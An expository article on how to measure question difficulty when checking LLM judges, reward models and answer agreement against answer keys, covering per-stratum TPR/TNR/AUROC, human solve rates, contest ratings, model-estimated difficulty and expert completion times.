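# Measuring question difficulty when testing evaluation proxies against correct answers

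## What an evaluation proxy is, and why its validity is reported by difficulty

An evaluation proxy is an easily obtained signal used in place of checking whether a response is correct. A chemist may take an hour to check one answer to a graduate-level question, and a language model can write thousands of answers in that time. So developers score the answers with a proxy and use the scores to compare models, pick one answer out of several, or reward a model in further training.

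Three proxies are common. A judge is a language model that reads a question and a response and outputs a verdict, correct or incorrect, without access to the right answer; many papers say "verifier" instead. A reward model outputs a number rather than a verdict. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people prefer get higher numbers. Agreement between repeated answers needs no second model at all: one model answers the same question many times, and the signal is how often it lands on the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, defines it as

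$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of samples (50 in most of the study) and $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number that gave the most common answer. If 45 of 50 samples give option B, then $C = 0.9$, and a developer who trusts the proxy accepts B.

None of these signals uses the correct answer, so each can be high when the response is wrong. Ding lists several ways that samples can agree on a wrong answer. They may all rely on the same memorised shortcut or misconception, or the model may favour one position in a multiple-choice list. A judge can share a misconception with the model it grades, and a reward model can score a response highly for its length or neat formatting.

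### Testing a proxy against an answer key

To find out how often a proxy is wrong, a tester needs a validation set, which is a set of questions and responses with known correctness. An answer key, made up of reference answers or tests, defines which responses count as correct. For a multiple-choice question the key is a letter, and for a programming task it is a set of tests that the code has to pass. The tester marks every response against the key, runs the proxy on the same responses with the key hidden, and compares the two sets of results.

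Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a validation set of this kind, and researchers still use it, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). They took five benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question, so the wrong answers are the models' own mistakes. The researchers removed every question that a model had got right in all its attempts or wrong in all of them, since no reward model can pick a better response there. With some exceptions, they also dropped questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. This filtering makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes most of the easiest and hardest questions for each model.

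Language models sometimes also help mark answers against an answer key. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 receives the reference answer and decides only whether a model's final answer means the same thing. GPT-5 is not a proxy in the sense used here, because it does not have to work out the right answer.

Such a test measures validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid if its scores reflect the concept the researcher set out to measure, and reliable if repeating it gives the same score. A judge that rejects the same correct proof every time is reliable but wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues also point out that early work on judges mostly looked for correlation with human ratings, which is only as good as the ratings. An answer key is a more dependable standard,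 at least where the key is right.

### The measures

Suppose a judge reads 200 responses, half of them to easy questions and half to hard ones. The counts here are invented.

| Responses | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Easy questions, incorrect | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Hard questions, correct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard questions, incorrect | 16 | 64 | 80 |

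The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the proxy accepts. Over the whole table, it is (76 + 10)/100, or 0.86. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect responses that the proxy rejects, here (16 + 64)/100, or 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the medical names for these rates, sensitivity and specificity. Other papers, including *Noisy but Valid* (2026), report the false positive rate, which is 1 − TNR.

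Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, which is 0.83 for this judge. The base rate is the share of responses in a group that are correct, which is 0.8 for the easy questions, 0.2 for the hard ones and 0.5 overall. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but plain accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) does. For example, a judge that accepted everything would be right on 80% of the easy responses in the table.

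TPR and TNR require a yes-or-no verdict. A reward model gives a number, and so does agreement, which means that someone has to choose a threshold, and both rates move when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice. The curve plots TPR against 1 − TNR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the proxy scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as half, which is how *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines it:

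$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the correct response and $s^-$ the score of the incorrect one. For example, if three correct responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.4, there are six pairs. The correct response scores higher in three of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, about 0.58. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every correct response above every incorrect one gives 1.

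A judge that only accepts or rejects also has an AUROC. The correct response outscores the incorrect one when the judge accepts the first and rejects the second, which has probability TPR × TNR. They tie when the judge accepts both or rejects both. Adding half the probability of a tie gives (TPR + TNR)/2, which is balanced accuracy, so readers can compare judges and reward models on the same scale.

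### Why one overall figure is not enough

The judge's TPR is 0.95 on the easy questions but 0.50 on the hard ones, where it rejects half of the correct answers. The overall TPR of 0.86 in the table is closer to the easy figure because most of the correct responses are to easy questions. Balanced accuracy also drops, from 0.875 on the easy half to 0.65 on the hard half, which the overall figure of 0.83 doesn't show.

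This would matter less if people used a proxy only on the mix of questions they had checked it on. But questions with a dependable answer key tend to be ones somebody can already solve, and a proxy is most useful where nobody has the answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case. It collects 500 questions that had gone without any answer on Stack Exchange websites for at least two years, and uses judges to screen language models' attempts at them. Because these questions have no answer key, Nie, Liu and colleagues tested the judges on 500 questions sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions with answers, and on 30 Stack Exchange questions with answers. They then used the judges on the unsolved set. This works only to the extent that the judges behave the same way on the unsolved questions as on those with answers.

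Carrying a figure over can do real damage, and the table is enough to show how. Lee and colleagues recommend a standard correction that turns $\hat{p}$, the share of responses that a judge accepts, into an estimate of $\theta$, the share that are really correct:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

For a new batch that resembles the hard half of the table, correcting with the overall rates gives a less accurate estimate than the raw acceptance rate. The judge accepts 26% of the responses, and the formula gives (0.26 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.86 + 0.80 − 1), about 0.09, but the true share of correct responses is 0.20. With the hard questions' own TPR of 0.50, the formula gives exactly 0.20. The correction still works when the share of correct responses changes, but not when the TPR comes from questions of a different difficulty.

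For this reason, testers sort the validation set into difficulty groups, or strata, of questions with similar assigned difficulty, and report TPR, TNR or AUROC for each group. For instance, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, split their questions into four equal groups, from hardest to easiest, and compare TPR and TNR across them.

There is a subtler reason for the split. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out that a single global figure mixes two abilities. A proxy may track which questions tend to get good responses, and it may track which of several responses to one question is the good one. The law of total covariance separates them:

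$$\text{Cov}(J, O) = \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid X],\, \mathbb{E}[O \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(J, O \mid X)\big]$$

Landesberg writes this for choices between two responses, but it also holds for a single verdict $J$, a correctness label $O$ and a question $X$. The term before the plus sign is large when the proxy accepts more responses on questions where more responses are correct. The term after it is large when the proxy can tell right from wrong responses to the same question. If a proxy recognised easy questions and accepted every response to them, without telling right from wrong within a question, the total would come entirely from the first term. Within a group of questions of similar difficulty, the first term shrinks if the grouping captures difficulty well, and what remains is closer to the ability most users expect a proxy to have.

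AUROC has the same weakness, because the random correct and incorrect responses it compares usually belong to different questions. Frick and colleagues partly correct for this by rescaling the 32 scores for each question to a common range before computing AUROC. Agreement can't be corrected this way, because $C$ is one number per question, attached to the majority answer. Its AUROC therefore depends entirely on differences between questions, and much of what it measures may be question difficulty.

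### Responder, judge and difficulty panel

Every test of a judge has a responder, the model that writes the responses (papers often say "generator"), and a judge, which rates them. Reporting validity by difficulty first requires a difficulty panel, the people or models whose results determine how hard each question is.

The panel can be a group of exam takers who have never seen the models, or it can consist of models, in which case one model may fill two or all three of the roles. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same 15 models write the responses and judge them, and their average success on each question defines its difficulty. The roles overlap differently in the filter that Nie and colleagues used to find hard questions. GPT-4o attempts the question and a second model, o4-mini, estimates how likely the attempt is to be correct, so the difficulty rating is itself a judge's output.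 Such arrangements are convenient, but they can introduce circularity, a dependence between the difficulty measure and the result that researchers use it to explain.

### What "difficulty" can mean

A question's difficulty depends on who is answering it. The filter in *UQ* has o4-mini separately estimate the chance that GPT-4o's attempt is correct and the chance that experts in the field could solve the question. A question survives only if the first estimate averages at most 40% and the second at most 70% over three runs. The two can differ, since a question about an obscure statute may be hard for most lawyers but easy for a model whose training data included the text.

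A question can also be hard to solve and easy to judge. Finding the prime factors of a large number is laborious, but checking a proposed factorisation takes only multiplication. Zhou and colleagues use this example to illustrate what some researchers call verification asymmetry. Conversely, almost anyone can write a plausible summary of a long report, but checking it for omissions means reading the report. The difficulty of judging directly affects a judge's errors, yet most available measures record how hard a question is to solve. Judging difficulty also depends on the response as well as the question, because one wrong answer may contradict itself in the second line while another misses a single case that is easy to overlook. Partly for this reason, Frick and colleagues sampled responses from four different models, expecting that a stronger model's responses might be harder to evaluate.

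Difficulty measures also differ in when they are available. A subject label or the error rate from last year's exam is available before any model runs, whereas a model's success rate is available only afterwards, and only if there is an answer key to mark the attempts. The success rate is good enough for explaining a finished test, but it does not help a user decide whether to trust the judge on a new question. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their measure an "oracle" one, and repeat their analysis with an estimate of difficulty that needs no answer key.

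Researchers measure difficulty in five main ways:

- The human solve rate is the share of a stated group of people who answer a question correctly; *KCSAT-ML* gives the complement, official error rates, for 339 exam questions.
- Expert time is how long a person with the relevant training needs to finish the task.
- Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty and solver ability together from a table of right and wrong answers.
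- Model panels supply either a mean pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a question, averaged over the models, or cross-model disagreement, which is how much the models differ in their answers or in which of them are right.
- Domain tags, such as "organic chemistry" or "graduate level", stand in for difficulty without anyone having to attempt the question.

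## Difficulty from human solve rates

Classical test theory, an approach to educational measurement that is older and simpler than IRT, uses the human solve rate as its index of difficulty. If $N$ people answer question $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 when person $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, the index is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij}$$

The name is a little confusing, because a higher index means an easier question. Many datasets give the error rate, $1 - p_i$, instead.

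The index has sampling error, which shrinks as the panel grows. The standard error of $p_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$. For a question that half the population can solve, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three people, about 3 points with 300, and about a tenth of a point with 200,000.

The index also depends on who sat the exam, and adding more people doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose 80% of students who took an advanced mathematics course can solve a question, and 30% of other students can. If equal numbers of each sit the exam, the index is 0.55. If the other students outnumber the advanced ones four to one, it is 0.40, so most people now miss the same question. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) describes this dependence as a limit of the classical index that IRT addresses. When the index is used to test a proxy, it measures how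 hard a question is for the people who sat the exam, so the report should say who they were.

### Error rates from a national exam

*KCSAT-ML* measures difficulty using error rates from a very large group of test takers. The benchmark contains 664 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, which roughly half a million students take each year, and 339 of the problems have an error rate. *KCSAT-ML* describes these rates as official, but the body that runs the exam does not release figures for single questions. The rates come from EBSi, the public educational broadcaster's learning platform, which collects answers from a large share of the test takers straight after each exam. The 325 problems without a published rate are mostly easier ones, so easy problems are underrepresented among those with rates.

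The researchers sorted the 339 problems into three bands, using thresholds they fixed in advance. This is also good practice when testing a proxy, because a tester who picks the boundary after seeing the results can adjust it until the proxy appears to break down.

| Band | Examinees who got it wrong | Problems | Of these, short-answer in the original exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–50% | 148 | 37 |
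| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 30 |
| Hard | 76–100% | 78 | 69 |

The models' average accuracy falls across the bands, from 45.7% to 32.5% to 25.3% when they have to answer at once, and from 83.0% to 69.7% to 58.6% when they can reason first.

Exam setters already indicate each problem's difficulty by making it worth 3 or 4 points. To see whether the error rates add anything, the researchers regressed each problem's average model accuracy on each signal separately. Without reasoning, the share of the variation in accuracy between problems that the signal accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.27 for the error rate and 0.15 for the points. With reasoning, it was 0.18 and 0.05. Another regression combined both signals with the exam track, the length of the problem text and whether there was a figure. Removing the error rate reduced explanatory power the most in both conditions, while removing the points hardly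 lowered it when the models could reason.

Human solve rates predict the models' accuracy better than the exam writers' difficulty ratings do, at least when those ratings have only two values. With an $R^2$ of 0.27, solve rates still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Disagreement between the models predicted their accuracy far better, but the researchers rejected it as a difficulty scale because it is computed from the same outputs it would explain.

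The table also shows a problem with the bands. Only 9 of the 203 multiple-choice problems are in the hard band, against 69 of the 136 short-answer ones. Guessing probably explains part of this. If 20% of students know how to solve a problem and the rest guess among five options, 36% will get it right, and the error rate of 64% puts it in the medium band. The same problem without options would have an error rate near 80% and count as hard. (Examiners may also save the short-answer format for their hardest problems, so guessing need not be the whole story.)

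The researchers removed the options before giving the problems to the models, so on the 203 multiple-choice problems the models faced a different task from the students. This doesn't seem to change the order of the bands. On the 136 problems that needed no rewriting, accuracy with reasoning was 85.1%, 78.1% and 58.9%, close to the pattern for the full set. If a tester kept the original formats, a judge that reads option letters more reliably than typed answers would look worse in the hard band for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

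Error rates also depend on who took the test. Over the decade the exam had several tracks and elective subjects, with different students in each, and the benchmark pools them all. A calculus problem that 60% of calculus students got wrong goes into the same band as a statistics problem that 60% of statistics students got wrong, though the calculus problem may well be harder.

### Contest ratings

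On competition websites the make-up of the panel is a bigger problem still, because people choose which contests to enter. The usual remedy is to rate the problems and the contestants on one scale. The idea comes from the Elo system in chess, where the expected chance that a contestant with rating $r$ solves a problem with rating $d$ is

$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own, and about a 9% chance of solving one rated 400 points higher. Ratings can therefore distinguish problems that have the same raw solve rate but were attempted by contestants of different ability. If half of a group rated 1200 solve one problem, and half of a group rated 2000 solve another, both problems have a solve rate of 0.5, but their ratings are about 1200 and 2000.

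In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) collected data of this kind for three sets of questions. For programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, they used contestants' ratings and records of who solved each problem. For chess puzzles from Lichess, they used player and puzzle ratings. They fitted both datasets with Glicko-2, an extension of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating and allows for contestants who improve over time. For US school mathematics competitions (the AMC, the AIME and HMMT), they had only the percentage of students who solved each problem, and fitted an IRT model to those percentages.

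In the mathematics set, a 30% solve rate on the AIME indicates a much harder problem than 30% on the AMC, because students qualify for the AIME by doing well on the AMC. The percentages don't show which students solved which problems, so putting the two contests on a common scale requires an assumption about how much stronger the AIME entrants are. The Codeforces records are better evidence because they identify the contestants.

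Contest problems are also suitable for testing proxies because many have a reliable answer key. Ding and colleagues kept only Codeforces problems with extensive test cases, and dropped proof questions and others without a short, unique answer. The set therefore leaves out proofs, where no automatic check exists and people most want a judge. Contest ratings also reflect time pressure, which makes a problem harder to solve but has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to judge a solution.

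### What happens with three solvers

Most benchmark makers sort questions by difficulty after a few people try each one or a couple of experts rate it, as in the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA. They don't have solve rates from a national cohort or a contest site.

Suppose three people attempt each question, and the tester calls it hard if at most one of them succeeds. If a question's true solve rate is 0.7, the chance that all three fail is $0.3^3 = 0.027$, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is $3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.189$. These sum to 0.216, so the tester will call more than one in five such questions hard by chance. By symmetry, the tester will call a question with a true solve rate of 0.3 easy equally often.

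Suppose half the questions are truly easy and half are truly hard, and a proxy is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. In the group labelled easy, the proxy is right $0.784 \times 0.9 + 0.216 \times 0.6$ of the time, or 83.5%. In the group labelled hard, it is right $0.784 \times 0.6 + 0.216 \times 0.9$ of the time, or 66.5%. The measured gap is therefore about 17 points, although the true gap is 30.

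In general, if a share $m$ of each kind lands in the wrong group and the kinds are equally common, the measured gap is the true gap times $1 - 2m$. The size of the panel sets $m$:

| Solvers per question | Questions in the wrong group | Measured gap (true gap 30 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 17.0 points |
| 9 | 9.9% | 24.1 points |
| 25 | 1.8% | 29.0 points |

The problem is worse when hard questions are rare. If only a fifth of the questions are truly hard, then with three solvers, more than half of the group labelled hard consists of easy questions that the solvers happened to get wrong, and the measured gap falls to about 12 points. Testing the proxy on more questions makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not remove this bias.

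In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) used a panel of this size. They wrote Dutch word puzzles with three clues that point to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. They collected three answers to each of 200 test puzzles from nine native speakers, who were right 54% of the time. All three answers were wrong on 43 puzzles and right on 57.

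If every puzzle had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced about 19 of the first kind and 31 of the second. So the puzzles differ in difficulty, and the human groups' results reflect some of that difference. But a puzzle that half of all Dutch speakers could solve still has a one in eight chance of being among the 43.

### Where strong models leave the human scale

The same study shows what happens to a human difficulty scale as models improve. The columns give accuracy by the number of correct human answers, out of three.

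| Model | None right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-4.1, whose overall accuracy of 59% is close to the human figure, becomes less accurate with each harder group of puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% in every group except the hardest, the puzzles that all three people missed, where it scores 72.5%. Van Noord and Voors looked through those puzzles for an explanation but could not find a single cause.

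With only three answers per puzzle, some of the 43 may have been unlucky, as shown above. The Korean exam does not have that problem and shows the same pattern. For each model, *KCSAT-ML* fits a line that predicts the model's error rate on a problem from the students' error rate. A slope of 1 means that a problem 10 points harder for students is also 10 points harder for the model. With reasoning on, the slope was 0.88 for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small, weak model, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini got about 98% of the problems right, which leaves hardly any errors for human difficulty to predict.

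On medical questions, even fairly weak models have reached this point. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four exams with difficulty values from real test takers. One was the United States medical licensing exam (USMLE), where more than 300 medical students had answered each question. Of the third of USMLE questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. On the other three exams, which covered English reading comprehension and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, that share was between 22% and 32%. Almost no questions from the easiest third were failed by most models.

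A likely reason is that people find many medical questions hard because they have forgotten or never learned a fact, while language models were trained on the textbooks. If so, the students' solve rate on such a question is weak evidence of whether a model can answer it. It is probably also weak evidence of whether a model can judge an answer to it, since a judge model that can recall the fact can compare the answer against it. The claim about judging is an inference, because these studies tested how well models solve questions, not how well they judge other models' responses.

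### Asking a model how hard people will find a question

Human solve rates are expensive to collect, and a new question has none. A cheaper substitute is to ask a language model how hard people would find the question. Several studies have compared these estimates with real exam data, mostly using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in exactly the right order and around 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. Rank correlation is a suitable measure here because a tester who splits questions into equal-sized difficulty groups uses only their order.

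Brant and colleagues asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 multiple-choice questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They tried eight styles of prompt and compared the ratings with the official difficulty values, which come from an IRT analysis of students' answers. With each model's best prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. On average, every model underestimated the difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Every model also had a larger typical error than a rule that gives each question the average difficulty, though that rule can't sort questions by difficulty.

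This test was somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers translated the questions into English, and for the 38% that had pictures, they replaced the pictures with written descriptions, some of which were slightly wrong. Adding a constant to the ratings corrects the tendency to rate too low but doesn't change the order of the questions.

Li and colleagues used exams that were already in English and showed the models the correct answer along with each question, but the results were no better. The average correlation over models and exams was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 averaged 0.34. Telling the models to imagine that they were weak, average or strong students had inconsistent effects, although averaging each model's ratings over these prompts and the plain one raised GPT-5's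 correlation to 0.47. When the models took the exams in the role of a weak student, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, so it seems that they could not answer as if they knew less.

Those models are at least a generation old, and newer ones do better. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested current models on 201 questions from the doctors' exam and 158 from the licensing exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 reached correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.39 and 0.42. The ratings still bunched at the easy end. On a scale where the average question should sit near 50, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of the doctors' questions averaged 19 and never exceeded 68.

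Xiong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 study several hundred questions with known difficulty and write a guide to what makes them hard. With the guide in the prompt, models used more of the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly or clearly worse than they had without it.

If the ratings have a correlation of 0.44 with true difficulty and the two follow a joint bell curve, splitting the questions at the median rating will put about 65% of them in the correct half. For a proxy that is right 90% of the time on the easier half and 60% on the harder half, the measured gap would then be about 9 points instead of 30. Three human solvers gave a gap of 17 points in the earlier example, so a tester with a small budget would probably do better to recruit a few people.

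Li and colleagues also found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the human data. A difficulty scale made from such ratings therefore reflects judgments that the models share, and one of those models may also be the judge. The scale thus loses much of the independence that made human solve rates attractive. The ratings are also a poor measure of difficulty for the models themselves, since a model's ratings predicted its own mistakes with an average AUROC of only 0.56.

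### How human groups can flatten a breakdown

GPT-5.1 had no influence on which questions the Korean students got wrong. This is the great advantage of human difficulty groups, because if a judge does worse on the hard group than on the easy one, the reason can't be that its own errors defined the groups. The groups might still differ in something other than difficulty, such as the answer format in the Korean exam, but a tester can check for that and control for it.

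The cost is that a human group can mix questions that are easy for a judge with questions that are hard for it. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct responses to questions within its reach and 50% of correct responses to the rest. If the questions outside its reach make up 20% of the group that people find easy and 40% of the group that people find hard, and each question has equally many correct responses, the TPRs are

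$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

A reader would see a mild decline of 9 points, although the judge falls by 45 points on one set of questions. If the two shares were equal, the reader would see no decline.

The arithmetic resembles the example with three solvers, but adding solvers would not restore the full gap here as it would there. Even if every solve rate were exact, the gap would shrink because the people and the judge find different questions hard. A flat result across human difficulty groups is therefore weak evidence that a judge remains reliable on hard questions, and it gets weaker as the judge's abilities differ more from those of the people who sat the exam.

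## Difficulty from the time experts need

Solve rates suit exam questions because everyone gets the same limited time. But most competent engineers would eventually fix a bug in a large program, so the share who succeed depends mostly on the deadline. For tasks like this, researchers measure difficulty by how long an expert takes, so a four-hour task counts as harder than a ten-minute one.

### Where the times come from

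The best-known timings come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the largest set, HCAST, METR paid skilled professionals to work in the same computer environment as the AI systems, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The time $T$ assigned to a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts:

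$$T = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the times of the $n$ people who succeeded. A single slow person affects this average less than they would affect an ordinary average. For example, times of 20, 30 and 90 minutes give 38 minutes instead of 47.

A task in METR's data typically has only about four attempts, according to the statistical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). If one person's time is typically off by a factor of three in either direction, the geometric mean of four people's times is still typically off by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7.

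SWE-bench Verified uses estimates instead of timings. It is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check each fix. Contractors estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and put each task in one of four time bands. Kwa and colleagues later checked the bands with seven timed attempts at six tasks. Four tasks from the band "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two from the band "one to four hours" took between two and three hours. The people METR timed didn't already know the code, so the estimates may still be right for an engineer who did.

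Competitions provide a third kind of time. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from four hacking contests, in which teams exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string of text. It measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the first team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

| Tasks | Timed attempts | Time assigned to a task |
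|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | Hired professionals, typically about four attempts per task | Geometric mean of the successes |
| METR, short tasks (under a minute) | METR staff, three or four attempts per task | Geometric mean of the successes |
| METR, RE-Bench (seven research tasks) | Professionals told to score as high as possible in eight hours | Eight hours for every task |
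| SWE-bench Verified | None originally; METR later timed seven | A band that contractors estimated |
| Cybench | Teams in a contest | Time of the fastest team |

A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on how many teams entered. If teams' solving times for a task follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours, the fastest team's expected time is one hour when ten teams compete and six minutes when a hundred do. Zhang and colleagues caution that times from different contests are hard to compare.

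### Leaving out the people who gave up

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 at tasks under a minute. The times assigned to tasks exclude the failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom or missing expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues accept that the method makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

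Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and three others give up after 3, 6 and 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours. If the other three had finished when they stopped, the geometric mean for all six would be 3.2 hours, and the true figure would be higher because they needed longer. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, can include these people by treating the time spent on each abandoned attempt as a lower limit on the time needed.

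This bias makes a proxy appear to break down on shorter tasks than it does. If a judge starts to fail on tasks that take eight hours, but those tasks are assigned a time of four hours because only the fastest people finished, the judge will appear to start failing at four hours.

### Familiarity and tedium

The people METR timed were competent but new to the code, which made them much slower than its maintainers. Kwa and colleagues took several real issues from one of METR's own software projects and compared outside contractors with the engineers who maintain it. On the four tasks with both times, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a judge that fails on tasks that take a contractor eight hours is failing on tasks that would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

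According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, for the same reason. Dropping failures biases the times in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

The AI systems' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which gives some support for timing newcomers. But contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project. In one task, writing simple comments in ten files, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI systems failed in about 30 attempts.

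In another experiment, changes to a task made it slower for humans but easier for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the file names and reworded the question. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question referred to a report by a slightly wrong abbreviation. o1 often searched for that exact term, found nothing and guessed, whereas the new wording led it to search more widely. This is only one task, but on a scale based on human time, the version o1 found easier would be more than twice as long as the original.

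Long tasks can also be tedious without being difficult. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to tasks that would take people extremely long but that AI systems can do quickly, and concludes that human time can't explain every gain in AI capability. Converting 5,000 dates to another format by hand would take a day, but a short program does it in a second. But length matters when a model has to do the steps one by one, even if each step is easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. A judge of the 100-step task may also have to find one mistake among all the steps.

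### Guesses at the long end

*Think Fast* (2026) describes how an HCAST task's creator estimates the time it should take when no timed attempt succeeds. Such estimates are most common for the longest tasks, where timing people costs most. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in the January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

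In the same update, METR revised the time estimates of 26 existing tasks and also changed the definitions of half of them. Such revisions can move a task from one difficulty group to another even if the proxy's verdicts stay the same. A tester who reports that a proxy fails on tasks over eight hours is relying mostly on estimates to decide which tasks belong in that group. Errors in these estimates shrink the measured gap between groups, just as small panels of human solvers do.

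### Where time stops tracking difficulty

Across METR's whole suite, human time is a good guide to which tasks AI systems can do. In the original 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian used IRT to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, then fitted a curve that converts human time into that difficulty. But with time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take people 30 minutes are therefore barely harder for an AI system than 3-minute tasks, while 5-hour tasks are much harder than 30-minute tasks.

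Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that this often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time spent on a 5- to 15-minute task.

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) judged it fairly unlikely that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time humans need for it would push results outside its existing margins of error. But Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fell outside those margins for some of the six AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

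The flat stretch could mislead someone testing a judge. Suppose the judge's TNR falls steadily as tasks get harder for AI systems. TNR would be almost the same for tasks of 2–8 minutes and 8–30 minutes, then drop suddenly in the next group. The judge would appear to get much worse at 30 minutes, although the sudden drop comes from the time scale.

Outside software, the time humans need may be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and later work that found human time a weak predictor on a broad range of workplace tasks.

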